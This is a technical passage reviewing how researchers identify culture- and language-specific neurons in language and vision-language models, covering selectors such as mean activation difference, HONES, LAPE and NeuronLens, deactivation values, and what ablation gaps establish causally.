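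Neurons with a high mean activation clearly matter more than random ones, but less than those HONES finds. The size of the gap depends on the model. For questions in Qwen, mean activation came close to the gradient method, but in LLaVA it did only a third as much damage. Measuring a neuron's push towards the answer isn't always better. HONES without its attention heads does this, and on questions in Qwen it did half as much damage as mean activation.

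The "mean activation" in this comparison is a plain mean, not a difference between groups. The mean activation difference might do better, because subtracting the mean on other tasks would remove neurons that are active on everything. Wang and colleagues also ranked methods by total damage, but someone looking for culture-sensitive neurons wants damage confined to one group.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the scores by trial and error instead of calculating them from a formula. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components as they are, and replaces the others with their values from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores to make the model more likely to give its original answer. This produces a single ranking that should work for any k.

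On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6 for identifying connections between components, against 1.95 for the runner-up. In a separate comparison on individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, it again had the best score on the benchmark's main measure. An older gradient method was competitive on a second measure, which rewards finding a small set that preserves the answer. None of the listed baselines ranks neurons by activation alone, so the study doesn't show how much worse a difference in means would perform.

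All these methods need an output to explain, and some need matched pairs of inputs. The mean activation difference needs only labelled inputs, so one could use it to narrow half a million neurons down to a few thousand, then rank those by their effect on the answer. However, the first step would discard any neuron that has a large effect on the answer but whose activation differs little between the groups.

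### Differences below zero

The mean positive activation, M, treats every negative gate activation as zero. Suppose a neuron's gate input u_n is always −1.28 on questions about Ireland and always −5 on all others. SiLU gives gate activations of about −0.28 and −0.03. With a v_n of 3, the neuron adds about −0.84 times its output vector for Ireland and −0.10 times that vector for other countries. M is zero for both groups, so the score is also zero.

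Some neurons do work this way. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied neurons that give very different values for similar inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they set negative values of u_n to zero for about 1 per cent of the neurons in each layer. For any given input to the layer, this does not change the neuron's M.

Clamping this 1 per cent of neurons made the models much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Clamping an equal number of random neurons had little effect on grammar. As a second control, Kong and colleagues chose neurons that respond similarly to similar inputs, and clamped enough of them to make the model equally bad at predicting text overall. This took 20 to 50 per cent of each layer, depending on the model, but the models still did well on grammar. The damage from clamping the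 original 1 per cent was concentrated on words such as determiners and auxiliary verbs.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* finds a similar pattern for languages. The method compares the full distribution of a neuron's gate activations in each language, and selects neurons whose distributions for one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with the rest. Between 63 and 72 per cent of the neurons it selected for English had a negative average on English text.

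Those neurons also had a distinct role. The researchers tried to switch a model's output between English and six other languages by overwriting the activations of both languages' neurons. They then counted how often the output was in the intended language.

| English neurons used | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| Positive average on English (68 neurons) | 15% | 96% |
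| Negative average on English, all | 75% | 71% |
| Negative average on English, top 68 | 76% | 43% |
| Chosen by LAPE (61 neurons) | 1% | 97% |

A selector that uses only positive values would find the neurons that produce English but miss most of those that help the model switch away from English.

Averaging all gate activations, including negative ones, would fix part of this problem and needs only one more running sum per neuron and group. In the example above, the plain means are −0.28 and −0.03, a difference of −0.25. The method would also have to keep large negative differences as well as positive ones, and drop the activity gate, because it removes neurons that are mostly below zero.

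Deactivation, by contrast, sets the gate activation to zero whether it is positive or negative. So when Zhao and colleagues switch off a neuron they chose for its positive activations, some of the damage may come from losing its negative ones.

### What the gate leaves out

The gate activation doesn't include the neuron's output weights or v_n, the number from the MLP block's second branch. If v_n is positive for Ireland and negative for the other countries, a neuron can push the residual stream in opposite directions for the two groups and still have a mean activation difference of zero. If the gate activation differs between groups but v_n is close to zero, a neuron can have a high score and barely affect the residual stream.

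Recording the full product g_n v_n would avoid both errors, but not every selector can use it. In the language study, the researchers selected neurons using either the gate or the product, then overwrote the gate activations in both cases so that only the selection differed. They measured selectivity, the increase in loss on the target language divided by the increase on the others.

| Selector, Llama-3.1-8B | Chosen from the gate | Chosen from the product |
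|---|---|---|
| Comparison of full distributions | 273.7 | 193.9 |
| LAPE | 22.8 | 4.5 |

LAPE loses most of its selectivity with the product because the product is positive about half the time in every language, so firing probabilities differ little between languages. A difference in means doesn't depend on how often the product is positive, so it may work better, but the study didn't test one. Both selectors worked better with the gate than with the product. This suggests that ignoring the second branch does little harm when choosing neurons, at least for languages.

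Because of this omission, the list may include neurons with no effect and leave out others that matter. The omission doesn't invalidate the deactivation tests, since zeroing the gate removes a neuron's entire contribution.

### Is zero the right value for "off"?

The damage from deactivating neurons depends partly on the value that replaces their activations. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared two replacements, zero and the 10th percentile of each neuron's activations, using Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and a Vietnamese reading test. They chose one set of neurons by how often their activations exceed a high threshold. Setting these neurons to zero left the score at 74.5, compared with 74.6 for the unaltered model, while setting them to their 10th percentile reduced it to 6.5.

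Mondal and colleagues conclude that zero may not be a true "off" value. They also say that zeroing neurons does little harm to task performance. This held on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points with either selector. On the reading test, it held only for the first selector. Zeroing the neurons chosen by LAPE cut the Vietnamese score from 74.6 to 45.0.

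Replacing an activation with its average on the other groups is a milder intervention, because it usually keeps the neuron within its normal range. It also fits the question better, because for Ireland it would show what happens if these neurons respond to questions about Ireland as they do to questions about other countries. The language study uses this method.

Comparing the selected neurons with random ones only partly solves the problem. In the culture study, layer-matched random neurons had about the same small effect as random neurons from the whole model, so depth alone doesn't explain the damage from setting ConAct's neurons to zero. But many random neurons are barely active, so setting them to zero hardly changes anything, while doing the same to selected neurons may change their activations a lot.

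The language study also controlled for the effect of large shifts in arbitrary neurons. For each selected neuron, it took a random one from the same layer and shifted it by the same number of its own standard deviations, usually about two. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the random neurons raised the loss by 0.013 on both the target language and the others. Overwriting the selected neurons raised it by 1.198 on the target language and 0.006 on the others, which large shifts in arbitrary neurons can't account for. The same control would be useful for neurons chosen by the mean activation difference.

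### One neuron, several concepts

Replacing a neuron's activation removes everything the neuron does, even if the replacement value is well chosen. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to dogs at low activations and to snow at its highest. The neuron's mean activation combines the two responses, and deactivating the neuron removes both.

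*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) proposes switching off a neuron over only part of its range. The method, NeuronLens, records a neuron's activations on one class of text and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It sets the neuron to zero only when its activation lies between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ. If another concept produces activations outside this range, the neuron still responds to it.

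They tested the method on text classification. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on the class they tried to erase and on the other classes. DBPedia-14 has 14 categories of encyclopedia article, and AG-News has four categories of news.

| Model and dataset | Erased class, whole neuron off | Erased class, range off | Other classes, whole neuron off | Other classes, range off |
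|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |

In GPT-2, most of the damage to other classes came from activations outside the erased class's range. In Llama, the other classes still lost between 48 and 66 points, so the ranges for different concepts must overlap a lot.

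These neurons are coordinates of the hidden state near the end of the model, not of the MLP's hidden layer. Haider and colleagues also switched off far more of them than the culture study did, up to half of the coordinates in GPT-2. The method may therefore not bring similar gains when applied to 1 per cent of the MLP neurons. It would still be easy to combine with the mean activation difference. One could select neurons by their difference in means and switch them off only when their activations fall within the range typical of the target group. If the cross effect shrank while the self effect stayed the same, that would suggest that some of the neurons are involved in several groups at different activation levels.

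### Selective damage and useful control

Mondal and colleagues tested whether adjusting the neurons for a language improves a model's performance in that language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu. During the test, they replaced the activations of the neurons for the test language with fixed values derived from Wikipedia text in that language.

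This didn't reliably help. Setting LAPE's neurons in Llama to their average values changed accuracy from 80.5 to 79.5 per cent in Vietnamese, from 75.0 to 75.2 in Hindi and from 70.0 to 70.4 in Urdu. In Mistral Nemo, accuracy in Hindi fell from 76.1 to 69.8 per cent. Results on the reading test were more erratic. In Llama, exact answers in Chinese rose from 56 to 61 per cent with one selection method and fell to 10 per cent with the other. Training only the selected neurons in the MLP blocks did no better than training random ones.

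Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons also carry information needed for the task, and that overwriting them destroys it. The type of intervention may be part of the cause, because giving a neuron the same value on every token removes any information it carried about individual words, even if the neuron serves only one language.

Gentler adjustments can help a little. Wang and colleagues took some of the neurons that HONES found and used labelled examples to learn a separate multiplier for each. Accuracy on questions about pictures rose from 65.2 to 67.3 per cent in LLaVA and from 67.5 to 69.1 per cent in Qwen. Using a multiplier of two for all of these neurons gave 66.1 and 67.7 per cent, and learning multipliers for random neurons gave 65.3 and 67.6 per cent. Multiplication keeps the variation between tokens, but learning the multipliers requires training data for the task.

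Whether changing neurons works also depends on the behaviour one wants to control. In the language study, overwriting fewer than a hundred English neurons, along with those for the other language, changed the language of most outputs. But changing which language a model writes in is simpler than making it reason better in that language. Similarly, if a model gets worse at questions about Ireland when it loses certain neurons, those neurons may still be unable to supply facts about Ireland that the model never learned.

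### What a self-cross gap establishes

A clear gap in the expected direction shows that a set of neurons, taken together, matters more for its own group's questions than for other groups' questions. This is a causal result, because the researchers changed the neurons and measured the answers. With suitable random controls, the gap also shows that the number of neurons and their depth in the model don't explain the damage. The result holds for the inputs and replacement value the researchers used. It doesn't show whether the neurons respond to the culture or to something that occurs with it in the data.

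A high score shows very little about whether any one neuron causes the behaviour. Switching off about 5,300 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B lowered accuracy on the target culture by 4.64 points. That averages less than 0.001 points per neuron, far below the 0.75 points that a single answer out of 133 is worth. The total would be the same if 50 of the neurons accounted for the whole drop and the other 5,250 had no effect. Switching off a high-scoring neuron could even slightly improve the answers.

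Testing neurons one at a time could miss some that cause the behaviour. If two neurons carry the same signal and the model needs only one of them, switching off either one alone has no effect, but switching off both does. *Matryoshka Attribution* points out that a complete causal account would have to cover every combination of components, which takes 2^n runs of the model for n components. That many runs would be impossible for 5,300 neurons.

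Smaller tests could still narrow down which neurons matter. One could switch off random halves of the list many times and estimate which neurons tend to be in the halves whose removal does harm. Measuring the score the model gives the correct option, instead of whether its answer changes, would reveal effects too small to change an answer. One could also try the reverse test that Arora and colleagues use, keeping the selected neurons and setting the rest to their averages. With only 1 per cent of neurons intact, the model would probably fail at everything, so one would have to restrict the averaging to a pool of neurons it can do without. If the Irish neurons then preserved the answers about Ireland better than another culture's neurons did, they would be both necessary for those questions and part of what is sufficient to answer them.
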